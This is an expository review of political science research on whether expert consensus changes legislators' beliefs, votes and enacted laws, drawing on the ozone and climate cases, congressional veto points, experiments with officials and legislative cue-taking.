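# Whether Expert Consensus Moves Legislators: The Evidence from Political Science

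## What expert consensus is and where it could affect a law

Political scientists have long asked whether agreement among experts changes what elected legislators believe, how they vote and which bills become law. Some cases suggest that it does, and others that it doesn't. In March 1988 the United States Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by 83 to 0, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*. But Congress has never enacted a general price on carbon dioxide emissions, although climate scientists broadly agree that those emissions are warming the planet.

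The ozone case in particular has fed a belief that science drives policy so long as scientists agree. Critics call this the linear model, in which researchers establish a fact and political action follows. In *Ozone and climate governance*, the sociologist Grundmann (2018) argues that the model misdescribes both the ozone and climate cases. He considers ozone the easier problem because it involved few producers and had cheap substitutes, while carbon dioxide comes from nearly everything an industrial economy does. That is plausible, but the two cases differ in so many ways that nobody can tell from them alone which difference mattered or how much the scientists' agreement added.

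### Agreement on what?

Expert consensus means broad agreement among the people who study a question. The usual evidence for it is a survey of researchers, a review of the published literature, or a joint assessment, such as a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

Expert consensus also changes over time, so a claim that experts agreed needs a date. Christie (2009), in *The scientific consensus*, traces several reversals in scientists' views of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that the Montreal Protocol restricts. Scientists at first thought CFCs were among the safest chemicals in use. By 1978 they agreed only that CFCs might be a serious danger, which nobody had yet confirmed. Concern then eased as refined models predicted smaller losses of ozone, and it returned when researchers discovered the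 ozone hole over Antarctica.

Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* reviews how philosophers approach the questions of when agreement belongs to a research community as a whole and when outsiders may rely on it. Researchers can agree because they share a bias. This possibility matters less for the political question, since legislators could respond to a mistaken consensus as readily as to a sound one.

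The content of the agreement matters a great deal. Someone who reports that experts agree may mean they agree that a harm exists, that it has a certain size, or that a certain policy is the right response. These are separate claims, and climate change shows how much expert agreement can vary among them.

Experts agree strongly that the harm exists. Grundmann describes this agreement as covering minimal statements, such as that human activity most likely caused the observed warming. Experts agree less about the size of the harm. In its fifth assessment report, the IPCC judged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C in the long run. Grundmann points out that the problem could look minor at one end of the plausible values and catastrophic at the other. The panel's 2021 report narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4 °C, which still leaves plenty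 of room for dispute about how much a government should spend.

There is much less agreement on remedies. Grundmann lists twelve serious proposals, among them nuclear power, carbon taxes at low or high rates, emissions trading, vegetarian diets and the abolition of capitalism. Many of them contradict each other, and he sees no prospect of scientific advice settling the matter. That slightly overstates the problem, because economists can agree on which of two instruments cuts emissions more cheaply, and this is agreement about a remedy. But it comes from a different group of experts and leaves open who should pay and whether to act at all.

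A senator can accept everything the IPCC has found about the cause of warming and vote against a carbon tax without contradicting those findings. A survey showing that nearly all experts agree a harm exists is weak evidence of what they want a legislature to do.

### The steps from agreement to statute

Even when experts agree on a policy as well as a danger, several things must happen before their agreement can change the law. First, a legislator has to hear of it. *Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, starts from the fact that members of Congress are politicians who must find expertise elsewhere, and committees choose whom they invite. The legislator then has to believe the experts, which is not automatic when the finding is unwelcome. Next, the legislator has to take a position based on that belief, against whatever voters, donors and party leaders prefer. The remaining steps are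 outside the legislator's control. A bill has to reach the agenda and survive every stage at which someone can stop it.

Small losses at each step of such a path can add up to a large one. The best illustration comes from outside legislatures. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) asked 1,229 Canadian social scientists how their work from the previous five years had been used. Of these, 868 had passed results to the practitioners concerned, and 800 thought that practitioners had read and understood them. Only 630 reported that practitioners had cited the work in their own reports, 534 that practitioners had made some effort to adopt the results, 460 that the results had influenced a decision, and 412 that they had been applied. Each step lost fewer than three in ten of the researchers who reached it, but together the steps lost about two-thirds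 of them.

These figures probably overstate the influence of research, because the scholars were judging their own influence and an answer of "sometimes" counted as success. Different factors helped at different steps. Personal and institutional links with users were associated with results being delivered and read, but did not predict success at any later step. Users' receptivity, as the scholars perceived it, predicted success at five of the six steps. If legislatures work similarly, a campaign that gets a consensus in front of lawmakers may do little to help at the later steps.

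AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of an article by the policy scholar Carol Weiss, gives an older list of conditions that points in the same direction. For a study to solve a decision-maker's problem, its findings must be clear and well supported, arrive while the decision-maker is wrestling with the issue, and not run against strong political interests. Expert consensus helps make findings clear and well supported, but it doesn't affect when they arrive and does little to overcome political interests.

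### Committees, sixty votes and the veto

A veto point is a stage at which a committee, a chamber, a supermajority rule or an executive can stop a bill. Much of the research on experts and lawmaking concerns the US Congress, which has many veto points.

*Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide by Congress's own research staff at the Congressional Research Service, explains that a newly introduced bill normally goes to the committee responsible for its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and the chair decides which ones get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A bill that the chair ignores usually goes no further. Even a bill that clears its committee is not guaranteed a floor vote. In the House of Representatives, the leaders of the majority party largely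 decide which bills reach the floor, and in the Senate, the majority leader usually proposes which bills to consider.

In late 1987, for example, a Senate committee passed a bill to cut the emissions that cause acid rain, but the majority leader, Robert Byrd, refused to bring it up, according to *Acid Rain* (1988), a scorecard entry by the League of Conservation Voters, an advocacy group. A poll of senators' opinions on acid rain would not have shown this obstacle.

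In the Senate, a simple majority cannot end debate on most bills, so opponents can hold a bill up indefinitely, a tactic known as the filibuster. Ending debate, or cloture, takes three-fifths of all senators, normally 60 of the 100. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains that most bills need such a vote at least twice, first on the motion to take the bill up and then on the bill itself. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) reports that the Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, their largest Senate majority since 2009, but will still need Republican votes to pass most legislation. Budget measures are the main way to avoid the filibuster. The Fulcrum, a news site about American democracy, notes that two of the most contested bills of 2025, including a large package of tax and spending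 changes, were exempt from it.

Both chambers must then approve the same text, and the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, and Congress rarely manages it. The president's view also shapes bills well before Congress sends them for signature.

Unlike statutes, treaties need the approval of two-thirds of the voting senators and no vote in the House. The Montreal Protocol, the standard example of science influencing a legislature, therefore did not have to pass the House.

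Few bills of any kind become law. TribLive, a Pennsylvania news site, reported from GovTrack's figures that 79 measures became law in the first fourteen and a half months of the Congress that began in January 2025. At that pace, members would introduce more than 23,000 measures over two years and enact about 130, or one in every 180. The odds for a serious bill are better, since the count includes resolutions that cannot become law and leaders sometimes fold a stalled bill into a larger one. The official tally is also low, with the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) counting 32 public bills enacted between January and June 2026. Because most bills fail with or without expert support, one bill's failure is weak evidence that consensus has no effect.

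### Belief, position, vote and law

Researchers measure the influence of experts on legislators in different ways. Some ask legislators what they believe. Others look at stated positions, such as public statements or cosponsorship (publicly signing on to a colleague's bill before any vote). Others use roll-call votes, which record each member's position by name. A few look at whether a law passed. Readers often treat a result on one of these measures as a result on all of them.

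Legislators' beliefs about the facts and their positions on a bill are what can most easily differ. A legislator may be persuaded that a chemical is harmful but still oppose a ban because they think it would cost too much or is popular only in other legislators' districts.

The link between position and vote is firmer, at least when the position is formal. In *Commitment and Consequences*, Bernhard and Sulkin (2013) examined every cosponsorship decision in the House from 1989 to 2004. Members seldom voted against a bill they had cosponsored. When they did, the choice looked calculated, and colleagues punished them by withholding support from their bills. Evidence that persuaded legislators to cosponsor a bill would therefore matter a good deal if the bill came to a vote. Most bills never do, and chambers decide many questions by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted.

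Even a recorded vote may not show whether a legislator wants a bill to become law. In 2021 House Democrats brought back about a dozen bills that had died in a Republican Senate, and twenty Republicans who had voted yes the first time voted no on at least one of them, according to Roll Call's *Why some Republicans switched votes on bills they previously supported* (2021). By then Democrats controlled the Senate, so the bills had a better chance of passing. The count alone cannot establish that this was why they switched, but voting yes carries less risk when a bill is sure to fail.

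Changing legislators' votes does not always change whether a bill passes. Suppose a scientific report moves five senators from no to yes, which would count as a large effect in any study of voting. If the bill started with 50 supporters, it now has 55, still short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. If it started with 57, the same five votes would be enough. The average effect on legislators therefore matters less than the effect on the few whose votes are decisive, who are often members of the other party.

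Conversely, a study of roll calls could miss experts' influence on a law. Experts might persuade one committee chair to write their recommendation into a budget bill that then passes on party lines. They would have changed the law, but the study would find that they had no effect on anyone's vote.

### Why cases seldom settle the matter

Most arguments about consensus and lawmaking rest on well-known cases, but in these cases expert agreement often did not clearly come before the law. Grundmann points out that perhaps the most important report on long-term ozone loss appeared in 1988, the year after governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol. By his account, the scientists who wrote it agreed that ozone was declining around the world but not on the cause. A consensus that formed after the negotiations cannot have produced them, though an earlier and weaker agreement that CFCs were a possible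 danger may have had some influence.

Legislators also cite experts for reasons other than having been persuaded by them. Landry and colleagues describe a symbolic use of research, in which decision-makers use findings to justify views they already hold. When many scientists testify before a vote, an outside observer can't tell from the hearing alone whether they changed legislators' minds or just supplied quotations.

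Other events that happen while experts agree could produce a law without their help. A manufacturer may find a cheaper substitute and drop its opposition, a disaster may put the issue on the front pages, or an election may give the committee a new chair. Some events also strengthen the consensus. The discovery of the ozone hole, for example, gave scientists new evidence and alarmed politicians at the same time. To separate these influences, a researcher would need cases in which experts agreed and nothing else changed, and there are few of them.

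The choice of cases also distorts the evidence, because people remember the ones with dramatic endings. Suppose experts agree on 100 issues and are divided on 20, and legislatures act on one issue in ten in both groups. That gives ten laws with consensus behind them and two without. Anyone who looks only at the laws will find that experts agreed in ten cases out of twelve, and may well conclude that agreement leads to legislation, even though it made no difference in this example. Testing whether consensus matters requires comparing how often laws follow when experts agree with how often they follow when experts do not. That comparison must include the forgotten issues on which experts agreed and nothing happened. Studying only famous failures misleads in the opposite direction.

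Experiments avoid these problems, but they are limited in what they can test. Researchers can randomly choose which legislators receive a summary of the evidence and then compare the two groups. They can't randomly assign a scientific consensus to countries or Senate majorities to parties. The strongest causal evidence therefore tends to concern what individual legislators believe, say and sometimes do, while evidence about enacted laws still comes mostly from case studies.

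## What legislators do when shown expert evidence

Researchers have used two kinds of experiment to study how politicians respond to evidence. In a survey experiment, they randomly vary what politicians read in a questionnaire and compare the answers. In a field experiment, they randomly choose which politicians get a briefing, an email or an invitation during their ordinary work, and record what those politicians do. Most participants hold local or state office, because members of national legislatures are few and hard to recruit.

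### Telling officials what experts concluded

Lee (2021), in *Do Policymakers Listen To Experts?*, ran the survey experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of expert consensus. The respondents were 690 state and local officials and legislative staff in the United States. On each of three issues, Lee told about half of them that experts from several universities had studied the matter and concluded that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, that genetically modified food is safe to eat, or that rent control does not increase the overall availability of affordable housing.

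People who read the message gave higher estimates of how many experts held the view, by 8 to 14 percent of the answer scale. Their own policy preferences moved less. On a seven-point scale from strong support to strong opposition, they shifted toward the experts' side by about half a point on modified food and on rent control. The shift on needle exchanges was about a quarter of a point, which could be chance. Lee then gave the message to the people who had not seen it and asked them again. Their answers moved in the same direction, but somewhat less.

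Lee concludes that policymakers follow the evidence whichever party it favors, but accepts that the data cannot rule out a partisan bias. People whose party already sided with the experts had little room to move further, which could hide such a bias. On rent control, Lee also measured the share of respondents who sided with the economists. The message raised that share by 21 points among Republicans, who already tend to dislike rent control, and by 5 points among Democrats.

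The message did not mention how many experts agreed, unlike a consensus message, which gives the share of experts who hold a view. Lee's results therefore cannot separate the effect of expert agreement from the effect of hearing from experts at all. The other experiments in this section vary whether politicians get evidence, how good it is and who delivers it, but none randomly varies how far the experts agree.

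The nearest substitute is a comparison of strong and weak evidence, which Daniel Bergan and three colleagues describe in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*. They showed 232 elected local officials in the United States evidence on two of four policies: stand-your-ground laws, a crime-reduction strategy called focused deterrence, cash assistance and rent control. Strong evidence came from multiple studies with large samples, and weak evidence from a single small study or an anecdote, such as a local news story about one cash program in Birmingham, Alabama. Strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, roughly twice the shift that Lee found, while weak evidence barely changed it. The researchers caution that partisan pressure may be stronger on high-profile issues such as vaccines.

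Both experiments included rent control. Support fell when Lee reported economists' finding against it, and rose by more than a point when Bergan and colleagues presented strong research in its favor. Both summaries may have been accurate, because a policy can help existing tenants and still fail to add housing. If officials move toward whichever summary they are given, whoever chooses the summary has considerable influence. Legislators usually hear different summaries from several people.

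### Misreading unwelcome figures

Politicians do worse when they have to interpret evidence themselves. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) tested 954 Danish city councillors for motivated reasoning, judging evidence by whether it supports what one already believes or wants. The councillors first gave their views on whether public or private suppliers should provide public services, a long-running dispute in Danish politics. Later in the survey, they saw invented figures about two suppliers and had to pick the better performer.

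In one version the suppliers were schools. One had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, and the other had 47 and 9. The first school has more satisfied parents, but the second has a higher satisfaction rate, so the second is the right answer. When the researchers called the schools A and B, about three-quarters of councillors answered correctly, and their political views made no difference. When the researchers called them public and private, political views mattered a great deal. Across this test and a similar one on road maintenance, 84 to 98 percent of councillors answered correctly when the figures fully suited their views, compared with 38 to 61 percent when the figures most contradicted them.

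In a third test, councillors compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation on one, three or five kinds of treatment. In each comparison, one provider was better on every treatment by about the same margin. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between councillors at opposite ends of opinion grew from 28 points with one treatment to 50 points with five. The researchers had expected more evidence to make the correct answer harder to miss.

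The gap widened mostly because the councillors who liked the answer did better. Their success rate rose from 77 to 92 percent, while the rate among those who disliked it hardly changed. The widening was statistically clear only where the private provider won. The safer conclusion is that more evidence of the same kind did not help the councillors who most needed it, not that it backfired.

In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, Dahlmann and Petersen still expect evidence to change politicians' attitudes eventually, because a politician who denies clear facts for long enough loses credibility. They may be right, but a survey completed in one sitting cannot test this.

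### From belief to policy: mayors in Brazil and Spain

Politicians can answer a questionnaire without committing to anything, so a better test is whether they act differently. The best-known test of this kind took place in Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with a nonpartisan association of municipalities that was holding a convention for mayors. They randomly selected 881 of the 1,818 mayors at the convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, an inexpensive policy that had increased tax payments in several randomized trials. About 38 percent of those invited attended.

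Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal staff whether their town was sending such letters. In the group without invitations, 32 percent of towns were sending them. Attending the session raised that figure by 10 percentage points. Because most of those invited did not attend, the invitation raised it by only about 4 points.

This is strong evidence that research can change policy, because the outcome was a real decision made long after the session. It is less clear that the research findings themselves caused the change. Some mayors may only have learned that reminder letters exist, and the researchers acknowledge that a recommendation without the evidence might have had a similar effect. A mayor can also adopt such a policy without persuading a committee or a chamber.

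Hjort and colleagues ran a separate experiment on 764 municipal officials' beliefs about programs for young children. To see a study's results, officials gave up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, they moved their estimates toward the study's findings, though about a quarter did not change theirs at all. They gave more weight to larger studies. The researchers found little sign that officials favored results that confirmed their views, but had limited statistical power to detect such a bias.

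The Brazilian mayors heard the evidence from an organization they trusted, whereas a Spanish experiment tested what happens when it comes from a political opponent. In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2024) arranged for different institutions to send local governments an earlier finding that towns could attract tourists by improving their Wikipedia pages. The senders included left- and right-wing think tanks and newspapers, and a foreign research institution with no obvious politics. The experiment covered 5,678 municipalities, some of which received nothing. The *American Economic Review* published the study in July 2026.

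Towns that heard from a think tank on their own side of politics were over 65 percent more likely to adopt the idea than towns that heard nothing, while those that heard from the other side were no more likely to adopt it. A briefing from the neutral institution had nearly half the effect of one from a friendly think tank, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from either that effect or zero. Nobody has a partisan reason to oppose a better Wikipedia page, so these differences must come from the sender.

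The officials opened material from opponents about as often as material from allies. In a follow-up survey experiment, García-Hombrados and colleagues described research to 1,600 policymakers showing that an apparently helpful policy did harm. Respondents believed the finding about equally when it came from a friendly or a neutral think tank, and much less when it came from an opposing one. So officials seem to discount an opponent's evidence after they have read it, and getting them to open the email does not prevent this.

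### The staffer and the lobbyist

Experiments inside legislatures have to measure smaller outcomes than a change of policy. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) mainly measured cosponsorship. Zelizer worked as an intern for the veterans' caucus, an informal group of members, in an American state legislature. He individually briefed 76 members of the lower house, each on four bills he had drawn at random from a list of sixteen that would benefit veterans. A short research report set out the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. Zelizer told members that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he did not discuss what interest groups or other politicians wanted.

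Members cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills on which they had a briefing and 8.1 percent of the others. Adjusting for differences between members and between bills reduces the gap only from 5.4 to 5.0 percentage points. That is a large effect for one short conversation, though the baseline rate was low.

The briefings mostly helped members do what they were already inclined to do. Zelizer measured each member's agreement with a bill's sponsor by how often the member had cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. For members with an average record of agreement, a briefing roughly doubled cosponsorship, from 5.1 to 10.7 percent. It made little difference for members who rarely agreed with the sponsor. Zelizer could not randomly assign agreement, so this pattern is weaker evidence than the overall effect, but it fits the Danish finding that evidence helps most when it is welcome.

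One of the sixteen bills had a serious drafting error that provoked opposition from powerful lobbyists, and Zelizer's briefings pointed out the error. The sponsor later corrected the bill, and 93 percent of the members without a briefing on it voted yes. Support was about 17 points lower among those with a briefing. This is a rare case of policy information changing a contested vote, though some of the briefed members may have acted on a warning that was already out of date. The evidence is also fragile, because only about 20 members had a briefing on this bill and Zelizer singled it out after the fact, which he notes makes a chance result more likely.

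A later experiment in the same legislature tested whether the same information works as well when it comes from an advocate. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) again used sixteen veterans' bills and randomly assigned 81 members to a briefing from the caucus staffer, a briefing from a citizen advocate, or no briefing. The advocate was a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues and was well connected in the legislature. Both men covered the same material in person.

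The raw figures overstate how persuasive the staffer was. Members cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills he briefed them on, compared with 13.5 percent for the advocate and 16.3 percent with no briefing. Each member heard about only four randomly drawn bills, and by chance the staffer's briefings covered two of the most popular bills unusually often. Many members would have signed those bills anyway.

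A hypothetical example shows how this can mislead. Suppose members sign 60 percent of popular bills and 5 percent of other bills, and briefings have no effect. If popular bills make up one-eighth of the control group's list, members will sign about 12 percent of it. If they make up a quarter of the staffer's list, members will sign about 19 percent of it. The 7-point gap would look like the staffer's effect, but it comes entirely from the mix of bills.

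Camp and colleagues corrected for this by comparing members' decisions on the same bill. The staffer's effect fell from 10.4 points to 4.0 (standard error 3.1), so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to +10 points. The advocate's effect was −1.2 points (standard error 2.1). The difference between the two men, about 5 points, could also be due to chance.

This experiment alone is therefore not enough to support the researchers' claim that the information worked when it came from the staffer. Zelizer's earlier experiment provides some support, since the same kind of briefing from the same caucus had a clearer effect of similar size. But nobody has yet repeated the comparison in which the staffer appeared to be more effective than the advocate.

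The evidence that the lobbyists had little influence is firmer. Three further experiments, each covering about 200 legislators in a northeastern state, tested whether college lobbyists working on education funding could get legislators to tweet their support. In the first two, the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet in support of two programs, but sent each legislator a research summary on only one of the programs, chosen at random. In the third, a random half of the legislators got an email about a single program and the rest got nothing. In none of the three did legislators who received the lobbyist's material on a program tweet in support of it more than those who did not, and hardly any legislators tweeted at all. Taken with the advocate's result, the margins of error make it unlikely that any lobbyist raised support by more than about 3 points.

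All four experiments, however, took place after other people had drafted the bills. Camp and colleagues point out that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, before a bill's contents are settled. They also cite an experiment by Grose and colleagues in which lobbying over dinner won public support from legislators while the same lobbying in the capitol did not. This suggests a personal relationship can matter more than the information.

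### Researchers who work with legislators' offices

One program tried to reach US congressional offices while they were still writing bills. In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly divided 96 offices into two groups during the 2019–2020 Congress. In one group, trained staff asked what each office wanted to know about child and family policy and arranged meetings with suitable researchers. The other group received links to public resources.

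Over the next six months, 23 percent more offices in the first group than in the second introduced child and family bills whose text referred to research. The staff who took part also valued research about 7 percent more highly as a way of understanding issues, but not as a direct basis for policy or as a way to support an argument.

These results show that a scientific organization can affect what Congress writes. It is harder to tell whether the organization improved the bills, because a bill could count as using research whether it cited a finding or merely called for a new study. Crowley and colleagues did not set out to increase the number of bills and did not measure votes. Since most bills die in committee, few of these are likely to have advanced much further.

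*SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) describes a related team's cheaper approach, tried on a much larger scale. During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, the team emailed research summaries to 3,034 state legislators on health committees and left another 1,016 as a control group. Each legislator in the first group, and any staff, received up to 75 emails. The summaries covered the pandemic and related problems such as substance use and violence, and recipients could reply to the researchers.

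The emails led to 24 percent more social media posts that mentioned COVID-19 and used research language. The absolute change was small. Over sixteen months, the average legislator wrote 1.59 such posts with the emails (up to 75 of them) and 1.36 without. Scott and colleagues searched for phrases such as "data shows" and did not check whether the posts described the research accurately.

### Can politicians both update and misread?

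Lee's respondents moved toward the experts even when the finding was unwelcome, while the Danish councillors misread figures they disliked. The two groups had different tasks. The Danes had to compare rates in a table without an expert's help, and a councillor who liked the first impression could stop there. Lee's respondents read the experts' conclusion in a plain sentence that was hard to misunderstand, even if they rejected it. If that explains the different results, a clear statement of what experts think may avoid some of the bias that affects how politicians read raw data.

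The two studies also measured different things. Baekgaard and colleagues tested whether councillors could read the figures correctly, but not whether their general opinion of private services changed. Lee did measure changes in opinion, but a politician can move a little and still stay on the same side. On rent control, Republicans and Democrats in Lee's control group were 29 percent of the scale apart. The message moved Republicans about 11 percent of the scale toward the economists and Democrats about 6 percent, so the parties ended up no closer together.

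Commitment to the issue probably matters too. Danish parties have argued for years about private provision, and about a quarter of the councillors had given the most pro-public answers possible. Fewer politicians have careers that depend on their position on reminder letters or modified food. The Spanish results suggest that the sender also matters, even on policies with no ideological content.

Some of the updating may be politeness, since someone who has just read what the experts think may give the answer the researcher seems to want. Hjort and colleagues raise this concern about their own beliefs experiment. But it poorly explains their other result, because few towns would start writing to taxpayers to please a researcher.

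The evidence fits the view that politicians respond to expert findings, but that this effect is smaller than the divisions created by their existing commitments. In Lee's rent control figures, both parties moved and the one that liked the finding moved further, which looks like a mixture of learning and motivated reasoning. A better test would use an issue that divides the parties, and give the same politicians raw figures on one occasion and an expert conclusion on another.

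### How close the experiments come to a contested vote

The clearest effects on what politicians do come from low-salience issues, which voters and lawmakers pay little attention to, such as Zelizer's veterans' bills. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its committee on veterans' affairs, so his briefings may have been the only detailed information many members received. An expert who briefs senators on a carbon tax competes with many more sources of information.

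Few field experiments cover the most divisive questions, because researchers need politicians' cooperation and get it most easily on uncontroversial topics. García-Hombrados and colleagues chose a policy that nobody would oppose so that they could isolate the effect of the sender. The existing experiments therefore do not show that evidence fails on prominent issues, and one can only guess how far their results would carry over. The effect seems likely to be smaller on those issues, since legislators have more to lose and hear from more people.

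A trusted source also appears to help, though it may not need to be neutral. The Brazilian association and the veterans' caucus were both nonpartisan, but in Spain a friendly think tank did at least as well as the neutral institution. Evidence seems to be less persuasive when it comes from the other side, or perhaps from a source with an obvious stake in the answer. A neutral source still has a practical advantage for a bill that needs votes from both parties, since a think tank friendly to one party is usually hostile to the other.

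Almost none of these experiments measured a contested roll-call vote, with the exception of Zelizer's flawed bill. Otherwise, the experiments measured beliefs, stated preferences, cosponsorship, the wording of bills, posts on social media and, for mayors, policies they could adopt themselves. Camp and colleagues mention another field experiment, by Yan, that examined support for legislation, but it tested phone calls, not expert evidence. Calls from an interest group's staff had no effect, but there was some sign that calls from constituents did.

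Cosponsorship is an uncertain proxy for votes. Bernhard and Sulkin found that members seldom vote against a bill they have cosponsored. But many members who would vote for a bill never cosponsor it, so gaining a cosponsor often doesn't add a vote. Only six of the sixteen bills in Zelizer's study reached the floor, and five of those passed with no votes against. Briefings may have added cosponsors to those five bills, but they could not have changed the result. Extra cosponsors can still help a bill reach the floor by showing that it has broad support.

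### What a 5-point or 10-point effect would add

Suppose effects of this size did carry over to votes, and a Senate bill has 53 of the 60 votes it needs to end debate, with 27 senators firmly against it and 20 undecided. A briefing that makes each undecided senator 5 percentage points more likely to vote yes would add one vote on average, because 5 percent of 20 is 1. A 10-point effect would add two. To add the seven votes the bill still needs, the briefing would need a 35-point effect, far larger than any in the legislative experiments.

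However, some of the undecided senators would vote yes anyway, and the importance of one or two extra votes depends on how many would. The table gives the average number of votes for the bill and, in brackets, its chance of reaching 60, assuming that the undecided senators decide independently of each other.

| Chance that each undecided senator votes yes without a briefing | No briefing | 5-point effect | 10-point effect |
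|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54 (under 0.1%) | 55 (0.2%) | 56 (2%) |
| 25% | 58 (21%) | 59 (39%) | 60 (58%) |
| 50% | 63 (94%) | 64 (98%) | 65 (99%) |

A 10-point effect nearly triples the bill's chances when the undecided senators lean against it, but not heavily. If they lean heavily against it, the bill is almost certain to fail even with the larger effect, and if they are evenly split, it will probably pass anyway.

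Real senators do not decide independently. Members of the same party often vote together, so a briefing that persuades one influential senator might gain several other votes, and a party leader's objection might cancel its effect on all of them. Opponents of the bill can also arrange their own briefings. If only 38 percent of the undecided senators attended, as with the Brazilian mayors, a 10-point effect on those who did would add about three-quarters of a vote.

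## How legislators take cues from colleagues, parties and experts

A briefing can affect legislators who never receive it, because legislators take cues from each other. A cue is a signal from a trusted source that lets someone take a position without studying the matter, such as a colleague's advice, a committee member's vote or a party leader's recommendation.

Members need cues because they vote on far more questions than they can study. In 1997 and 1998 the House held 1,187 recorded votes and the Senate 633, according to *Examining Legislative Cue-Taking in the US Senate* (Box-Steffensmeier, Ryan and Sokhey, 2015). The paper quotes Tom Daschle, a former Democratic leader in the Senate, describing how a senator might vote. A senator who is phoning donors has fifteen minutes to reach the chamber and arrives with aides whispering in his ear. "You don't have a clue what's on the floor," Daschle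 said. The senator asks the party leader, then checks a sheet on the clerk's table that gives the leader's recommendation.

*Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress* (Fong 2020) compares the ways members can decide how to vote. They can study a bill themselves or ask their staff to, but both are short of time. They can miss the vote, but that may hurt them at the next election. They can vote with the majority of their party, which works best when the party broadly agrees. Or they can follow a colleague who knows the subject and wants similar things. Such a colleague also understands how voters and interest groups are likely to react, which a scientist may not.

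### What members told interviewers

The classic evidence comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed a sample of House members in 1969. He asked about particular votes at the time or within a few days, so that members did not have to rely on old memories (Kingdon 2014, *Congressmen's Voting Decisions, 1969*, the project's archived data). He noticed that many members waited to vote until colleagues had voted.

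Haston (1974), in *Book Reviews: Congressmen's Voting Decisions*, reports that party leaders, ranking committee members and the executive branch had little influence on these decisions. This suggests members cared more about whom they trusted than about formal rank. But Kingdon studied a single Congress, when the parties were less united than they are now, so the finding about leaders may be out of date.

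Donald Matthews and James Stimson also interviewed House members for a 1975 book. They argued that members look for trusted colleagues who know more than they do, especially when an issue is new, complex or not ideological. Zelizer notes that, by members' own accounts, cues were important in about 40 percent of votes in Kingdon's study and 75 percent in Matthews and Stimson's.

These percentages may be too high, since a legislator who asks a friend for advice might have voted the same way without it. Voting records alone cannot show whether the advice changed the vote either, because legislators choose friends who already think like them.

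### When to believe a specialist

Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel developed the informational theory of committees in the 1980s. They started from the fact that a legislator who masters a subject puts in all the time and effort, while the whole chamber benefits. The specialist also has no easy way to prove that their advice is honest. The chamber can encourage members to specialize by giving committees special powers over bills in their field, but it still has to decide when to believe a committee's advice.

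An example shows why shared aims matter. Suppose a bill's benefits could be worth anything from $0 to $100 million, with every value equally likely, and only a committee specialist knows the figure. Another member will vote yes if she expects the benefits to exceed $60 million. Without advice, she expects $50 million and votes no.

If the specialist supports the bill whenever it is worth more than $40 million, a legislator can infer from his support that it is worth between $40 million and $100 million. Her estimate becomes the average, $70 million, and she votes yes. But if he would support the bill at anything above $10 million, his support raises her estimate only to $55 million, and she still votes no. He knows the exact figure in both cases, but his support is useful to her only when his aims are close to hers. His opposition would be informative even in the second case, because he would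 oppose the bill only if it were worth less than $10 million.

It follows that a committee whose members resemble the rest of the chamber can persuade it more easily than a committee of enthusiasts can, including when the committee passes on what scientists have concluded. Researchers have tested the theory by comparing committees' ideological makeup with that of the full chamber. Zelizer objects that such comparisons don't show whether information changes anyone's position.

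### Briefings that spread through shared offices

Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019) tests this directly by combining his two experiments on veterans' bills. Most members of that legislature shared an office suite with one or two colleagues. They could largely choose their officemates and usually picked friends from their own party. Zelizer had assigned briefings at random, so chance also determined whose officemate got one. This let him test whether members without a briefing on a bill were more likely to cosponsor it when their officemate had one.

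When neither officemate had a briefing, members cosponsored about 10 percent of the bills. A briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 percentage points (standard error 1.9) for the member who received it and by 3.5 points (standard error 1.6) for the officemate, so the effect on the officemate was about 80 percent as large.

The timing suggests that members copied their officemates' positions. According to *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019), sessions last about fourteen weeks and the briefings took place between weeks five and eight. Members who had a briefing began to cosponsor more bills around week eight or nine, and their officemates followed around week ten or even twelve. The indirect effect was 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor and only 0.3 points for those that died in committee, which fits Kingdon's observation that members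 look for guidance when they have to decide.

It may seem odd that neutral information raised support on average. Zelizer (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"*, offers a simple model in which legislators dislike risk. A legislator's expected payoff from a bill is

−(m − x)² − v,

where x is the outcome the legislator wants, m is the outcome they expect from the bill, and v is the variance, a measure of how unsure they are. A briefing that reduces v makes the bill more attractive even if m stays the same. A briefing can also reduce support by moving m away from x, as may have happened when Zelizer pointed out the drafting error in one of the bills.

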